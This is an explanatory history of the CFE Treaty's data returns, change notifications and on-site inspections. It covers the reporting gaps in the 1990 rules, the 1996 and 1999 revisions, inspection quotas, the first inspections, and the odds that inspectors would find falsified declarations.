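According to a US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *CFE/CSBM* (2008), the states met in Vienna from 12 to 15 December 2008 to exchange returns valid on 1 January 2009. Twenty-seven of the 30 members supplied the paper version. Russia, which had suspended the treaty a year earlier, sent nothing. The American mission was still waiting for Iceland's nil return, a statement that it had nothing to report, which would let other governments tell an empty inventory from a missing return.

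Belarus was the third state without a paper return. It had not delivered one for the first time, although it had supplied its data electronically. When an American delegate asked about this on 17 December, a Belarusian representative blamed "technical problems" and hoped to deliver the paper version early the following week. Georgia delivered its paper return late, citing technical delays, and took no part in the electronic exchange.

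Twenty-six states supplied both the paper and electronic versions, Georgia supplied only paper, and Belarus supplied only data. Belarus's lapse was more serious under the treaty, because the paper version was the official one and the members had promised only to try to supply the electronic one. For an analyst in another capital, though, Belarus's data file was probably more useful than Georgia's late paper version.

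Only Russia withheld all its figures for political reasons. The Vienna Document exchange, held on the same days, had more gaps. Forty-four states submitted paper returns, but Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which all had armed forces, had not yet submitted anything.

### The offices behind the returns

Before 1990, most European governments had little need for specialist staff. A 1986 agreement on military exercises, the Stockholm Document, obliged each state to accept no more than three inspections a year, and a section of the military staff could handle them. The CFE Treaty brought far more work. *New National Verification Agencies*, a chapter in a history of inspections under the treaty, describes how the NATO members organised themselves:

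| Country | Office | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Verification centre, set up in October 1990 | 65 in autumn 1990, 400 two years later |
| France | Verification unit at Creil, set up in September 1990 | About 100 |
| United Kingdom | Joint Arms Control Implementation Group (JACIG), set up in August 1990 | 120 at first, later just under 100 |
| Belgium | Verification unit in Brussels | A core staff; such units usually had 20 to 30 officers |
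| Italy | Verification centre | A core staff, with about 250 trained people in other units |
| Netherlands | Small section in the defence ministry | 15 to 18 more in the armed services |

The United States and the Soviet Union already had inspection agencies, created for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By the time the CFE Treaty was signed, these agencies had together carried out more than 400 inspections.

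The staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people worked on the returns. The French unit's hundred or so members were inspectors and escorts, and much of the growth in Germany's staff was presumably in the same roles. The Belgian unit's duties were closer to those of the officer who fills in the charts, since it collected all the data that the treaty required on the Belgian armed forces and sent them to the other members. It also led inspections abroad and prepared Belgian sites for foreign inspectors.

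In Britain, JACIG gathered the figures through an annual census. The census required all military formations and units to give details of their equipment, according to the UK Ministry of Defence (2016), and also supplied figures for the Vienna Document and worldwide exchanges. A single count saved the units work and made Britain less likely to give different figures for the same regiment in different exchanges, but an error in a unit's reply could pass into all three.

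### What Britain published

Governments could publish part of what they exchanged. The British defence ministry published national statistics from its returns every year, saying it did so to be publicly accountable for military equipment. The 2016 edition came out on 25 February with figures for 1 January, which the other members had received on 15 December 2015.

The tables listed Britain's holdings by model. The 253 tanks declared for January 2016 included 246 Challenger 2s, the army's current tank, and six obsolete Chieftains and Centurions that no longer worked. The ministry explained that such vehicles served as training aids, museum pieces and "gate guardians", old tanks displayed at barracks entrances. Britain counted them because they were at declared sites. For each of the other countries, the tables gave the total in each of the five limited categories beside its ceiling, and marked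 Russia's figures as unavailable from 2012.

The ministry did not publish the names or locations of units, or the number of weapons at each site. The public could therefore see from the tables that American tanks in the treaty area had risen from 61 to 108 in a year, but not where they were.

The totals also did not show the full size of an army. The British figures left out equipment in Afghanistan and the Falkland Islands, which were outside the area of application, and the ministry warned that the figures no longer gave a good estimate of everything its forces had. A fall in a country's total might mean that it had scrapped tanks or sent them abroad. The other members could find out which from the yearly summaries of movements, but readers of the published tables had only the totals.

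### Correcting the first returns

The first returns, in November 1990, needed many corrections. The protocol gave each state 90 days to correct its information on units, on equipment outside the armed forces and on declared sites. The corrected figures replaced the originals but still had to describe the position on 19 November 1990, the day of signature. A state that moved 50 tanks out of the area in December, for example, could not use the correction to remove them from its return, because they had been in the area when the treaty was signed.

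By mid-1991 almost every state had revised its data, often several times. One mistyped digit in a record number could make one brigade look like two. According to *Notification Requirements*, most revisions corrected technical errors, such as wrong identification numbers or a few units or weapons left out by mistake, although doubts about the Soviet totals were more serious.

States now catch some errors of this kind before the deadline by having their files validated at a data workshop, which the organisers of the Vienna Document exchange hold each year. A state that finds a mistake after submitting its files sends replacements with a notice describing the change.

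Software cannot determine whether a unit is in the right category. The answer to the Soviet query about British "regiments" listed as battalions affected inspections as well as the layout of the return. Suppose a British brigade and three of its tank regiments share one barracks. The brigade and everything under it form one object of verification if the regiments count as battalions, but if they count as regiments in the treaty's sense, each is a separate object and the site has at least three. Counting them as regiments would therefore raise Britain's total number of objects and the number of inspections it had to accept.

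Soviet representatives raised a similar question about some American battalions, which they believed were independent and might therefore have been separate objects. The United States explained its force structure in private talks with the Soviets and in the Joint Consultative Group.

Some questions about the charts stayed open for years. In May 1996 the members still had not agreed whether depots and designated permanent storage sites belonged in Chart I as well as Chart III, and they referred the question to the Joint Consultative Group.

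## Giving notice of changes between exchanges

Section VIII of the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required states to report two kinds of change between the annual returns each December. A state had to notify all the others at least 42 days before any permanent change in the organisational structure of its forces. It also had to notify them within five days after a unit's holdings in any of the five limited categories had changed by 10 per cent or more since the last annual return. This notice had to include the unit's actual holdings after the change.

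Watson (2020), citing a Council on Foreign Relations report by Kimberly Marten, says that tens of thousands of notifications were exchanged under the treaty. The figure does not separate change notifications from other kinds.

### One regiment, two notices

Suppose a state plans to raise the authorised strength of an armoured regiment from 40 tanks to 45 on 1 September. *Notification Requirements*, the US government's answers to the Senate in 1991, gives this increase as an example of a permanent change. On the American reading, the state must notify the other members by 21 July, 42 days ahead. The five extra tanks are also an increase of 12.5 per cent, so if they all arrive on 1 September, the state must send another notice by 6 September, giving the regiment's holdings as 45.

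The July notice covers a planned change, while the September notice covers tanks that have arrived. If the factory is late and the regiment still has 40 tanks at the end of the year, the state does not have to give the September notice. If the regiment's authorised strength stays at 40 but another unit lends it five tanks for the winter, no reorganisation has taken place. The state must then give a 10 per cent notice only if it has assigned the five tanks to the regiment, because the rule counts only assigned equipment.

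### Counting to 10 per cent

Small changes since the annual return add up. If a brigade has 100 tanks in the return and loses six in March, the state does not have to give notice. If the brigade loses another five in June, its total loss is 11 per cent, and the state must report holdings of 89 within five days of the June loss. The notice does not have to mention the March loss or explain what happened to the 11 tanks.

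The size of the unit determined how many items could change without a notice. The table applies the rule to the invented state's units and to the 100-tank brigade.

| Unit | Holdings in the return | Smallest change that required notice |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery battalion at Brenk | 18 howitzers | 2 (11.1 per cent) |
| 5th Tank Brigade | 31 tanks | 4 (12.9 per cent) |
| 4th Tank Brigade | 62 tanks | 7 (11.3 per cent) |
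| Larger brigade | 100 tanks | 10 (10 per cent) |

A unit with ten or fewer items had to report gaining or losing even one, so the rule was strictest for small units, where a change mattered least to the military balance.

It could also produce notices that seemed inconsistent. If the 4th Tank Brigade transfers four tanks to the 5th, the 5th grows from 31 to 35 and the state must report it. The 4th shrinks from 62 to 58, a loss of 6.5 per cent, which the state need not report. A foreign analyst who adds up the latest figures will find four more tanks than the state owns, and neither the return nor the notice gives the reason.

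### Changes that required no notice

If each of thirty 100-tank brigades gains nine tanks, none grows by 10 per cent, and the 270 additional tanks go unreported until December. The rule also covered divisions and corps, but a corps whose brigades have all grown by 9 per cent has itself grown by only 9 per cent. A state close to its ceiling could not legally have added so many tanks, but by May 1996 the members' combined holdings were well below the limits.

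The percentage applied only to the number in a category. A regiment could replace 31 old T-55s with 31 modern T-80s without giving notice, because it still had 31 tanks. It could likewise replace 40 armoured personnel carriers with 40 infantry fighting vehicles, although the treaty had a separate limit for infantry fighting vehicles.

Depots were another gap, because Section VIII refers to the parts of the annual return that cover formations and units, but not to the part that covers storage sites, repair units, training establishments and airfields. On a literal reading, a state could have moved 200 tanks from east of the Urals into an army depot in February and first reported them in December. The delay would have been harder to justify if the state had also listed the depot as a unit.

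The most important gap concerned movement. The 10 per cent rule counted the tanks assigned to a unit, wherever those tanks were. If the 4th Tank Brigade drives all 62 of its tanks from Arnfeld to a training area near the border, its holdings and its place in the chain of command stay the same, so its state does not have to send a change notification. The return still correctly lists Arnfeld as the brigade's peacetime location. Large exercises came under the Vienna Document instead.

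Under the 1990 wording, a state could permanently move a unit without giving notice. The 42-day rule applied to the structure reported in Chart I, which lists units' names and chains of command but not their locations. A brigade could move to a barracks 300 kilometres away, and the state could wait until the next annual return to report the new location.

Peacekeeping missions raised a harder question, because equipment could leave a unit without changing the unit's assigned strength. A brigade that sends 31 of its 62 tanks on a United Nations mission for nine months without reassigning them still has an assigned strength of 62. In 1996 the members listed equipment temporarily away on United Nations or OSCE duty among the matters for the Joint Consultative Group to resolve.

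### Yearly totals and the seven-day rules

Some of the changes that states had not notified during the year appeared in December, in the yearly summaries of equipment entering or leaving service (Section IX) and the area of application (Section X). However, a tank that entered the area on 2 January would not appear until the summary handed over on 15 December, 347 days later.

Section X also required a state to indicate whether any equipment that had entered the area was organised in a formation or unit. A hundred tanks that arrive as a complete brigade, with crews and commanders, are closer to ready for battle than a hundred that replace worn-out vehicles.

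The seven-day exemptions for short exits from the area (Section X) and for transit through it (Section XI) kept some movements out of the totals. A regiment could cross the Urals for a five-day exercise and return without a report. American tanks travelling from Texas to the Persian Gulf could spend five days in a Belgian port unreported, but the United States had to report them if their ship broke down and they stayed for ten.

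Longer absences can distort the totals. Section X covers equipment that has left the area only if it "remain[s] outside", but it covers all equipment that has entered. If 20 tanks leave on 1 March and return on 1 May, then on a literal reading the December summary should count them as arrivals but not as departures, because they are no longer outside. An analyst who adds the arrivals to last year's total would then overcount by 20.

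### New types and internal security forces

The treaty's lists of tanks, aircraft and other types might not include a weapon that did not exist in 1990 or was not in Europe then. The *Protocol on Existing Types* therefore required a state to give notice when it introduced a new type into the area. In 1991, after sending the F-117 stealth combat aircraft to the Paris air show, the United States gave notice of it as a new type. It also reported the aircraft's entry into the area, because the F-117 had stayed for more than seven days.

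A senator asked what would happen if the United States then based F-117s in Europe for months at a time. The administration answered that once the treaty was in force, further arrivals would have to be reported only in the yearly totals, because the type had already been notified. The aircraft would be open to inspection while they were in the area. Other governments could thus learn from the notice for a new type that an aircraft existed and should count, but the notice did not help them track its movements.

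Notices of individual types did not lead to an updated common list. The *Final Document of the First Conference* records that by May 1996 the members had not revised the lists since concluding the treaty, although they were supposed to do so periodically. They instructed their delegations in Vienna to revise the lists, remove types that did not meet the treaty's criteria, and consider doing the same every year.

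Article XII required a state to give notice, with numbers by type, when it reassigned tanks, artillery, infantry fighting vehicles, combat aircraft, attack helicopters or bridge-layers from its armed forces to its internal security forces, such as border guards. The list in the American answers omits armoured personnel carriers, although states had the most to gain from transferring these, since they then stopped counting against the limits.

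If an army hands 200 personnel carriers to the border guards by taking ten from each of twenty regiments that have 120 each, every regiment loses 8.3 per cent of its carriers, so no notice of a 10 per cent change is due. Other states would learn of the transfer in December, when 200 carriers appeared among the equipment removed from service and the regional totals for the border guards rose by the same number.

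The rule on new types did not apply to internal security forces. If a state bought a new model of fighting vehicle only for its border guards, other states would first learn of it from the annual return.

### "Permanent" and "temporary"

The 42-day rule applied only to "permanent" changes in structure, and the treaty does not define the word. In the American answers, a permanent change is any change in the basic organisation of a unit listed in Chart I, including a change in the table that sets how much equipment the unit should have. This is a broad reading, because Chart I contains no equipment figures. A government could argue more narrowly that a change counted only if it altered a line of the chart, for example when a regiment moved from one division to another.

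The difference matters for small increases. If a regiment's authorised strength rises from 40 tanks to 43, the increase is 7.5 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold for notice. On the American reading, the state must still give 42 days' warning, while on the narrow reading it need not report anything until December.

Article V allowed states to exceed the limits in the flank zone temporarily. The United States acknowledged in its answers that the negotiators had neither agreed on how long "temporary" could last nor discussed the question at length. They had, however, made clear that the provision was for limited reinforcements in exceptional circumstances, such as a crisis. The United States concluded that "temporary" could mean days, weeks or at most several months, but not years.

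Five years later, the question had practical importance for states that had Russian forces on their territory or feared having them. The flank agreement, reached at the 1996 conference, gave Russia the right to use temporary deployments "to the maximum extent possible", at home and abroad, subject to the consent of any host state. The members also promised to examine their different interpretations so that such deployments did not become indefinite. In a statement attached to the *Final Document of the First Conference*, Turkey said it wanted their duration clarified. Moldova stated that its constitution ruled out even temporary deployments by other countries.

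Georgia's parliament made the most specific request. In a declaration of May 1997, which the Dutch government as depositary lists with the *Final Document of the First Conference*, it asked for a definition of temporary deployment covering purpose, frequency, duration and location. Until the members agreed on one, Georgia would accept temporary deployments only for peacekeeping and exercises.

### What changed in 1996

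The review conference of May 1996 changed the notification rules in two ways. Annex B of its final document, printed in full in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, contains agreed interpretations that applied to all thirty members. Annex A, the flank agreement, placed extra duties on Russia and Ukraine.

The members first settled the baseline for a 10 per cent change. The 1990 text uses the last annual exchange. Annex B replaces this with the most recent update, which could be a change notification. The table shows the 100-tank brigade over a year under each rule.

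| Month | Event | Holdings | 1990 wording, read literally | 1996 interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Loses 6 | 94 | No notice | No notice |
| June | Loses 5 | 89 | Notice of 89 | Notice of 89 |
| August | Loses 1 | 88 | Notice of 88 (12 per cent below the return) | No notice (1.1 per cent below 89) |
| October | Gains 12 | 100 | No notice (same as the return) | Notice of 100 (12.4 per cent above 89) |

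Under the 1990 wording, the state would have had to report the loss of a single tank in August but not the gain of 12 in October. Other governments would have ended the year believing that the brigade had 88 tanks when it had 100. Under the 1996 interpretation, if the state reported honestly, their latest figure could not be wrong by 10 per cent or more for longer than the reporting deadline.

The members loosened that deadline slightly by agreeing that five days meant five working days, so a change on Friday 7 June 1996 had to be reported by Friday 14 June instead of Wednesday 12 June.

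Annex B also dealt with several changes that the 1990 text had missed:

- A state had to give 42 days' notice before changing the name of a formation or unit.
- It had to give 42 days' notice before creating or relocating an object of verification, which covered the brigade that moves permanently to another town.
- On the fifteenth of each month, it had to report any objects of verification that had closed within the last month.

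These notices helped inspecting states, because a team that relied on the December return might otherwise have travelled to an empty barracks. A brigade exercising away from home required no notice, because it had not relocated. The members also left part of the 10 per cent rule unsettled and asked the Joint Consultative Group to reach a "common understanding" of the obligation.

The flank agreement required Ukraine to report changes of 5 per cent, instead of the usual 10, in the Odessa region, where it could have no more than 400 tanks, 400 armoured combat vehicles and 350 artillery pieces. If Ukraine had based its 400 tanks there in four brigades of 100, each brigade could have lost four tanks without a notice, for a total of 16, compared with 36 under the usual rule.

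Russia reported data on the original flank area every six months, which let the other treaty parties follow the reduction it had to complete there by 31 May 1999. Until then, it could keep up to 1,897 tanks and 4,397 armoured combat vehicles in the area. After that, the limits were 1,800 and 3,700.

The members applied the reporting duties provisionally from 31 May 1996. The smaller flank zone, which was Russia's main aim, had to wait until all thirty had approved the agreement, which entered into force on 15 May 1997. In the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), the State Department lists the immediate start of reporting as a benefit of provisional application for the United States and its allies.

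### What the adapted treaty would have required

The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) went much further, but it never entered into force. It would have kept the 42-day and 10 per cent rules, written the 1996 interpretations into the text, and applied the 10 per cent rule to storage sites and other installations that were objects of verification. Notices would also have had to give the source of any equipment a unit gained and the destination of any it lost.

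This would only partly have explained the four tanks that pass from the 4th Tank Brigade to the 5th. The notice for the 5th would have had to give the source as a transfer within the armed forces, so nobody would have suspected that the tanks were new. But it would not have had to name the 4th, because a notice had to identify the losing unit only if that unit's holdings had also changed by 10 per cent or more.

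The larger innovation was to report where equipment actually was, in addition to the unit that owned it. Other states could not have checked the new territorial ceilings from peacetime addresses alone. The main new notices were these:

| Occasion | When the notice was due |
|---|---|
| Every quarter: each state's tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery actually present, by territory | 31 January, 30 April, 31 July and 31 October |
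| Every quarter: each state's combat aircraft and attack helicopters actually present in the area | The same dates |
| Change of 30 tanks, 30 armoured combat vehicles or 10 artillery pieces in one territory | Within five working days |
| Rise of 18 combat aircraft or 18 attack helicopters in a state's total | Within five working days |
| Transit of ground equipment through another member's territory | By the day of entry, with numbers and route within five days |
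| Exercise that would take a territory above its ceiling | 42 days in advance |
| Deployment for a peace operation on another member's territory | Within five days, then every 90 days |

Every quarter, each state would have reported how much ground equipment it had in every territory, and each host would have reported how much was on its soil, including foreign equipment. Germany and the United States would both have given a figure for American tanks in Germany, and the other members could have seen any difference.

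Fixed numerical thresholds would also have required states to report the increase that percentage thresholds missed. Suppose the thirty brigades are all in one country and each receives its nine extra tanks from abroad, one brigade at a time. After the fourth delivery, the country has 36 more tanks than it last reported, which is above the threshold of 30. It must report again after every fourth delivery, so it sends seven notices, and only the last 18 of the 270 tanks go unreported until the next quarterly report.

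The adapted treaty's reporting rules set no general limit in days for "temporary", but they would have made a long deployment harder to overlook. A state whose equipment abroad took the host's territory above its ceiling would have had to give the purpose and expected duration within 21 days, and then an update every 90 days until the excess ended, or about a dozen updates over three years.

A move within one country would still not have triggered the new thresholds unless it crossed into or out of a part of the country with its own limit. A brigade could have driven 100 tanks from one end of Poland to the other without changing Poland's total.

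## Inspecting a sample of the declared units

Article XIV of the treaty gave every member the right to send officers to count the equipment that another member had reported. The return listed the places to visit and the numbers to expect.

### The quotas

The *Protocol on Inspection* set each state's passive quota as a percentage of the objects of verification in its return, and the percentage varied by treaty phase. The last column of the table applies the rules to a state with 200 objects and no foreign forces on its territory.

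| Period | Inspections, as a share of objects | Of which challenge inspections, at most | With 200 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days, July to November 1992 | 20 per cent | 15 per cent | 40, including 6 challenges |
| Each of the three reduction years, to November 1995 | 10 per cent | 15 per cent | 20, including 3 challenges |
| Next 120 days, to March 1996 | 20 per cent | 15 per cent | 40, including 6 challenges |
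| Every year from then on | 15 per cent | 23 per cent | 30, including about 7 challenges |

Inspection rates were highest in the two 120-day periods because each followed a complete new set of figures, first for holdings before reductions and then for holdings after them. In the years between, inspectors could also watch states destroy their surplus equipment. Those visits did not count against the quota, and no state could refuse them.

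Every state with objects of verification had to accept at least one inspection a year. The invented state has four objects, and 15 per cent of four is 0.6, so the minimum applies.

No state could use more than half of another's quota in a calendar year. A state could inspect each other member of its own group up to five times a year, and these visits also counted against the quota. Koulik and Kokoski calculated that the six eastern states could in principle have made 150 such visits a year. The group's quota was 15 per cent of its 1,507 objects, or about 226 inspections, so the eastern states could have used two-thirds of it on one another, although they were not supposed to do so merely to keep NATO's inspectors out.

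### Why the quota counted units

The formula for inspection quotas was one of the main disputes over verification in the negotiations. NATO wanted each state's quota to depend on the size of its territory and the number of weapons there. The Warsaw Pact wanted it to depend on the number of units, storage sites and training camps. According to independent estimates, NATO's formula would have led to about 350 inspections a year in NATO countries and 800 in the east. Soviet officials thought that so many visits were unjustified. They calculated that five teams a day, each visiting two or three units, could inspect 1,200 to 1,800 Soviet units in the first 120 days.

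NATO officials objected that counting units would distort the quotas, because some states had fewer weapons per site than others. The Warsaw Pact's formula prevailed, and the figures of February 1991 support the objection. The eastern group had declared about 21 tanks for each object of verification and NATO about 13. At a quota of 20 per cent, NATO therefore had to accept 380 inspections and the eastern group 301.

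NATO did better on the percentages. The head of the Soviet delegation, Oleg Grinevskiy, first argued that 7 to 8 per cent would be enough, then offered 15 per cent for each of the two checking periods and 10 per cent for the years during and after reductions. The final figures were higher in every period except the reduction years.

Counting units also gave governments a reason to reduce the number that counted. A support battalion with two armoured personnel carriers was one object, and so was a regiment with 90 tanks. Inspectors could skip the battalion and use the inspection quota it added on the regiment. A state that removed the last two carriers from each of 100 such battalions would give up only 200 carriers, but it would have 100 fewer objects and face 15 fewer inspections a year, which could have gone to its tank regiments. The number of Soviet objects fell from about 1,500 to fewer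 than 1,000 around the time of signature, partly because support units had lost their equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Merging units had a milder effect. If a state combines 100 tank battalions of 31 tanks into 50 regiments of 62, its yearly quota falls from 15 inspections to seven or eight. Each visit then covers twice as many tanks, so inspectors still see about 15 per cent of the state's tanks, but in about half as many places.

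### Challenge inspections

A member that suspected undeclared weapons could ask to inspect an area outside the declared sites. The area could cover up to 65 square kilometres and measure no more than 16 kilometres across. The host had two hours to answer. If it refused, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no treaty-limited equipment, and the request did not count against its quota.

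A government that made a challenge inspection gave up a visit to a declared unit, because an accepted challenge counted as one of the host's ordinary inspections. American teams made only one challenge inspection in the first 120 days, at Urechye in Belarus, where they had identified an apparent tank store missing from the 1990 data. Belarus agreed within two hours, and its officers said the store would appear in the return due a few days later. They let the team into the store but kept it out of areas belonging to two declared units on the same installation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspections*.

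In April 1994 an American team used a challenge to inspect coastal defence and naval aviation forces, which were not objects of verification, at Arkhangelsk in northern Russia.

### One inspection from notice to report

The first American inspection under the treaty took place at a tank depot in Buy, a town about 250 miles from Moscow. The table lists its timing, taken from the Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Inspection*, beside the protocol's limits.

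| Step | Limit in the protocol | Buy, July 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before arrival in the country | At least 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Arrival to naming the site | 1 to 16 hours | 7 hours |
| Naming the site to reaching it | At most 9 hours, or 15 in difficult terrain | 8 hours 55 minutes |
| Choosing the unit after seeing the site diagram | Within 30 minutes | Immediately |
| Briefing by the host | At most 1 hour | 42 minutes |
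| Time at the site | At most 48 hours | About 22½ hours |

The inspecting state's notice listed the point of entry, the time of arrival, the names and passport numbers of the inspectors (at most nine) and the kind of inspection, but not the site. Moscow was Russia's only point of entry in 1992, so Russia could not infer from this which unit the team would visit. The host sent copies of the notice to all the other members. At the airport, its escorts examined the team's equipment, which could include cameras, binoculars, night-vision devices, tape measures and laptop computers. The inspecting state paid for travel to the point of entry, and the host paid for transport, food and lodging from there.

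After the team named a site, the host had up to six hours to prepare it. On arrival, the team received a diagram showing the boundary, the main buildings and the areas belonging to each object. The team then chose one object and could inspect everything inside the boundary except areas belonging exclusively to another object, so it could inspect vehicle parks and workshops that several units shared.

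The commander or an escort then briefed the inspectors on the current holdings and explained any difference from the latest figure, whether from the annual return or a change notification. The host had to say where any missing equipment was, and where any extra equipment had come from, when it had left and arrived, and how long it would stay.

Suppose a team visits the 4th Tank Brigade at Arnfeld, for which the return lists 62 tanks. The brigade has since transferred four to the 5th Tank Brigade, too few to require a notice. The briefing has to account for the four, so the inspecting state learns of the transfer before the December return. Any member could also ask the inspected state to account for the total at division level. The 2nd Division still has 93 tanks, so the inspected state can show that none has disappeared.

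If more than 15 per cent of a unit's equipment in a category was away, the team could also inspect that equipment at its temporary location. At Arnfeld, ten absent tanks would be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Escort Mission* describes how a Russian team used this right in August 1992. The team reached an American barracks at Schweinfurt, found that all the tanks and most of the armoured combat vehicles had left for exercises, and followed them to the training area at Grafenwoehr.

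To count equipment, the inspection team could split into three groups and enter any building where the reported kinds of equipment were normally present. Escorts could keep inspectors out of a building if all its entrances were no more than two metres wide, because treaty-limited equipment would not fit through them. Escorts could also cover sensitive items and declare whole places sensitive, including prisons, but had to say whether any treaty equipment was inside and how much. If they kept inspectors out of an aircraft shelter, inspectors could have the aircraft brought outside. At sites of 20 square kilometres or more, the host had to provide a helicopter for up to an hour where safety allowed.

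Before leaving, the team wrote a report listing the number and type of every item it had seen. The escorts could add comments and had an hour to countersign. If the two sides could not settle a question of fact on the spot, the inspectors recorded it as an "ambiguity", with the host's explanation and any photographs. The protocol did not require the report to repeat the declared figures, so readers had to compare it with the return and later notices to find any differences, although teams often noted these themselves.

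At Buy, the latest data were 17 months old and listed no tanks and 31 armoured combat vehicles. The Russian briefing gave 996 tanks and 301 armoured combat vehicles, and the Russians attached a list of where the additional items had come from and when. The team counted everything twice and found one armoured combat vehicle fewer than the briefing had given, and 671 T-54 and T-55 tanks combined instead of 669. It counted 107 fewer T-54s and 109 more T-55s, which both sides attributed to the difficulty of telling the many variants apart.

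### Inspections made and differences found

NATO members planned 251 inspections in the east for the first 120 days and allotted 45 of them to the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States carried out 44 and cancelled one in Georgia because of unrest there. The eastern states used much less of their quota. In July 1992 a British minister expected Britain to receive about 30 inspections and carry out about as many, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament. In December the government reported in Hansard that Britain had carried out 21 and received seven.

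Travel costs were one reason for the gap. Russian teams inspected ten American sites on two trips, while American teams made 33 trips for their 44 inspections. NATO's schedule contributed to the number of American trips because each ally's three-day slots left little time for a second site and none for a third.

American teams made 51 declared-site and challenge inspections in the three reduction years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*. An annual table from the same organization gives 50 for those years and another 38 for the second 120-day period, seven of them challenge inspections. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH puts the total for all members at about 5,700 inspections from July 1992 to 1999. There is no complete list of every state's inspections before June 1994, so that figure is presumably an estimate and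 may include visits to watch equipment being destroyed.

There is no public figure for how often counts differed from declarations. The protocol barred states from publishing what an inspection had found unless the inspecting state agreed. Accounts of single visits suggest that counts often differed from the annual return, but that any differences from the briefing inspectors received on site were small. When a Russian team inspected five American sites in August 1992, the briefed and observed totals differed in some cases. The American escorts explained why, and the Russians noted the differences in their reports but declared no ambiguities.

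American inspectors declared eight ambiguities over access to declared sites in the first 120 days, about one for every five declared-site inspections, and seven in the reduction years, mostly over access. Russian inspectors declared four in their ten inspections of American sites. One concerned a site boundary, and the other three concerned vehicles that the Russians thought should count. They considered three engineer vehicles with short 165-millimetre guns to be tanks, and said that M-113 ambulances could become troop carriers again if the fittings were removed. The United States rejected both claims.

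### Where a site ended

The eight American ambiguities came from a change in how Russia, Belarus and Ukraine drew their sites. The Soviet diagrams had shown several units on one installation as a single declared site, but the diagrams in the returns exchanged in August 1992 gave each unit its own site. One diagram put the left side of a dormitory in one site and the right side in another. The shared areas between units belonged to no site, and escorts refused to let inspectors into them.

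The change also gave the host more warning. Previously, a team named an installation at the airport and chose the unit only after seeing the diagram, about an hour before counting began. If each unit was a separate site, the team had to name the unit at the airport, up to nine hours earlier. Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador, told the Joint Consultative Group in September that a host could use that time to move equipment across the road into another unit's site, where the team had no right to look.

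The Russian definition also caused a problem for Russia. In October, an American team was inspecting a regiment at Naro-Fominsk, near Moscow, when French inspectors asked to visit another unit on the same installation. The Russian general in charge wanted to refuse because the treaty allowed only one team at a site. But Russia had declared the two units as separate sites, so he had to let the French in.

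Russia corrected the entries in its return of December 1992, and later inspections confirmed the change, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*. Belarus and Ukraine kept the narrower definition, and American teams were still recording ambiguities about it in 1995.

### The odds of visiting a falsified unit

Suppose a state has falsified its entries for five units, and inspectors visit 20 per cent of its units, chosen at random. Each falsified unit has an 80 per cent chance of not being visited. The chance that inspectors miss all five is roughly 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance that they visit at least one is 67 per cent. The exact figure is slightly higher, at 68 per cent for a state with 100 units, because inspectors do not repeat visits, so each visit to a correctly declared unit leaves fewer of them to choose from. The table gives the simpler calculation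 for each of the treaty's rates.

| Falsified units | 10 per cent inspected | 15 per cent inspected | 20 per cent inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 15 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent | 56 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 10 | 65 per cent | 80 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 20 | 88 per cent | 96 per cent | 99 per cent |

A state hiding a few tanks at one barracks ran little risk of an inspection there in any one year, but a state that spread a large surplus over 20 units was almost certain to have at least one of them inspected. The risk also grew with time. If inspectors visit 15 per cent of units each year and the declarations for the same five units stay false for three years, the chance of at least one visit to those units is 91 per cent.

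Koulik and Kokoski instead fixed the share of falsified units and varied the number of inspections. If 10 per cent of an alliance's units held too many weapons, 40 random inspections would have a 99 per cent chance of reaching one. If 1 per cent did, even 100 inspections would have only a 63 per cent chance. They thought the second case was less worrying than it looks. To hide a surplus of a tenth of the alliance's weapons in so few units, each would have to hold about ten times what it was allowed, which satellites or other sources would surely detect.

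These odds assume that states used their whole quota on declared units. If 15 per cent of the inspections were challenge inspections, the chance of visiting at least one of five falsified units would fall from 67 to 61 per cent. Britain received seven of about 30 inspections in the first 120 days. Seven inspections would have given only about a 21 per cent chance.

Governments also did not choose sites at random. The Americans went to Buy because satellite pictures did not match the declared data. This approach improves the odds of detection when the intelligence is good, but units that nobody suspects receive fewer visits than the table assumes. Koulik and Kokoski recommended combining random and intelligence-based selection, partly because intelligence can mislead. Geography also limited the choice, since a team going on to a second site generally had to pick one that used the same point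 of entry or lay within 200 kilometres.

Inspectors who visited a falsified unit also had to notice the falsehood. If they did so in only half of such visits, the 67 per cent chance falls to 41 per cent. The host had a day and a half's notice that a team was coming and up to nine hours' notice of where, so it could move surplus tanks off the site. It could also leave them there and say in the briefing that they were temporarily there from another unit, but this was risky because the team could go to that unit next if the surplus exceeded 15 per cent. Keeping tanks in a depot that the state had left out of its return was safer, because the depot was not an object of verification and so could not be in the sample, and the host could refuse a challenge inspection.

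## How the two blocs cross-checked returns

States exchanged returns individually, not through NATO or the Warsaw Pact. Although the treaty's ceilings applied to groups of states, each state compiled its own return and gave it to every other treaty member, including its allies. Each government decided for itself whether to believe the others' figures. The Warsaw Pact had no joint arrangements for checking returns, and it dissolved in 1991, a year before states began to apply the treaty. NATO therefore did most of the organised comparison until 1993, when it began to share the work with its former opponents.

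### The Verification Coordinating Committee

In December 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, proposed that NATO set up a staff to coordinate inspections and help its members check compliance. Several allies rejected the plan, mainly because they feared American views would dominate, according to Koulik and Kokoski. The United States had more experience of verification than any other ally and was the only one with a full range of monitoring satellites.

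In May 1990 the allies created the Verification Coordinating Committee instead. Its founding task, as quoted in NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)* (2022), was to "oversee cooperation in inspection co-ordination and data management". Most allies sent two people, usually one each from the foreign and defence ministries, and the committee met about twice a month in 1991. A small support staff helped it coordinate inspections and manage data, and a separate group of data experts met regularly in Brussels.

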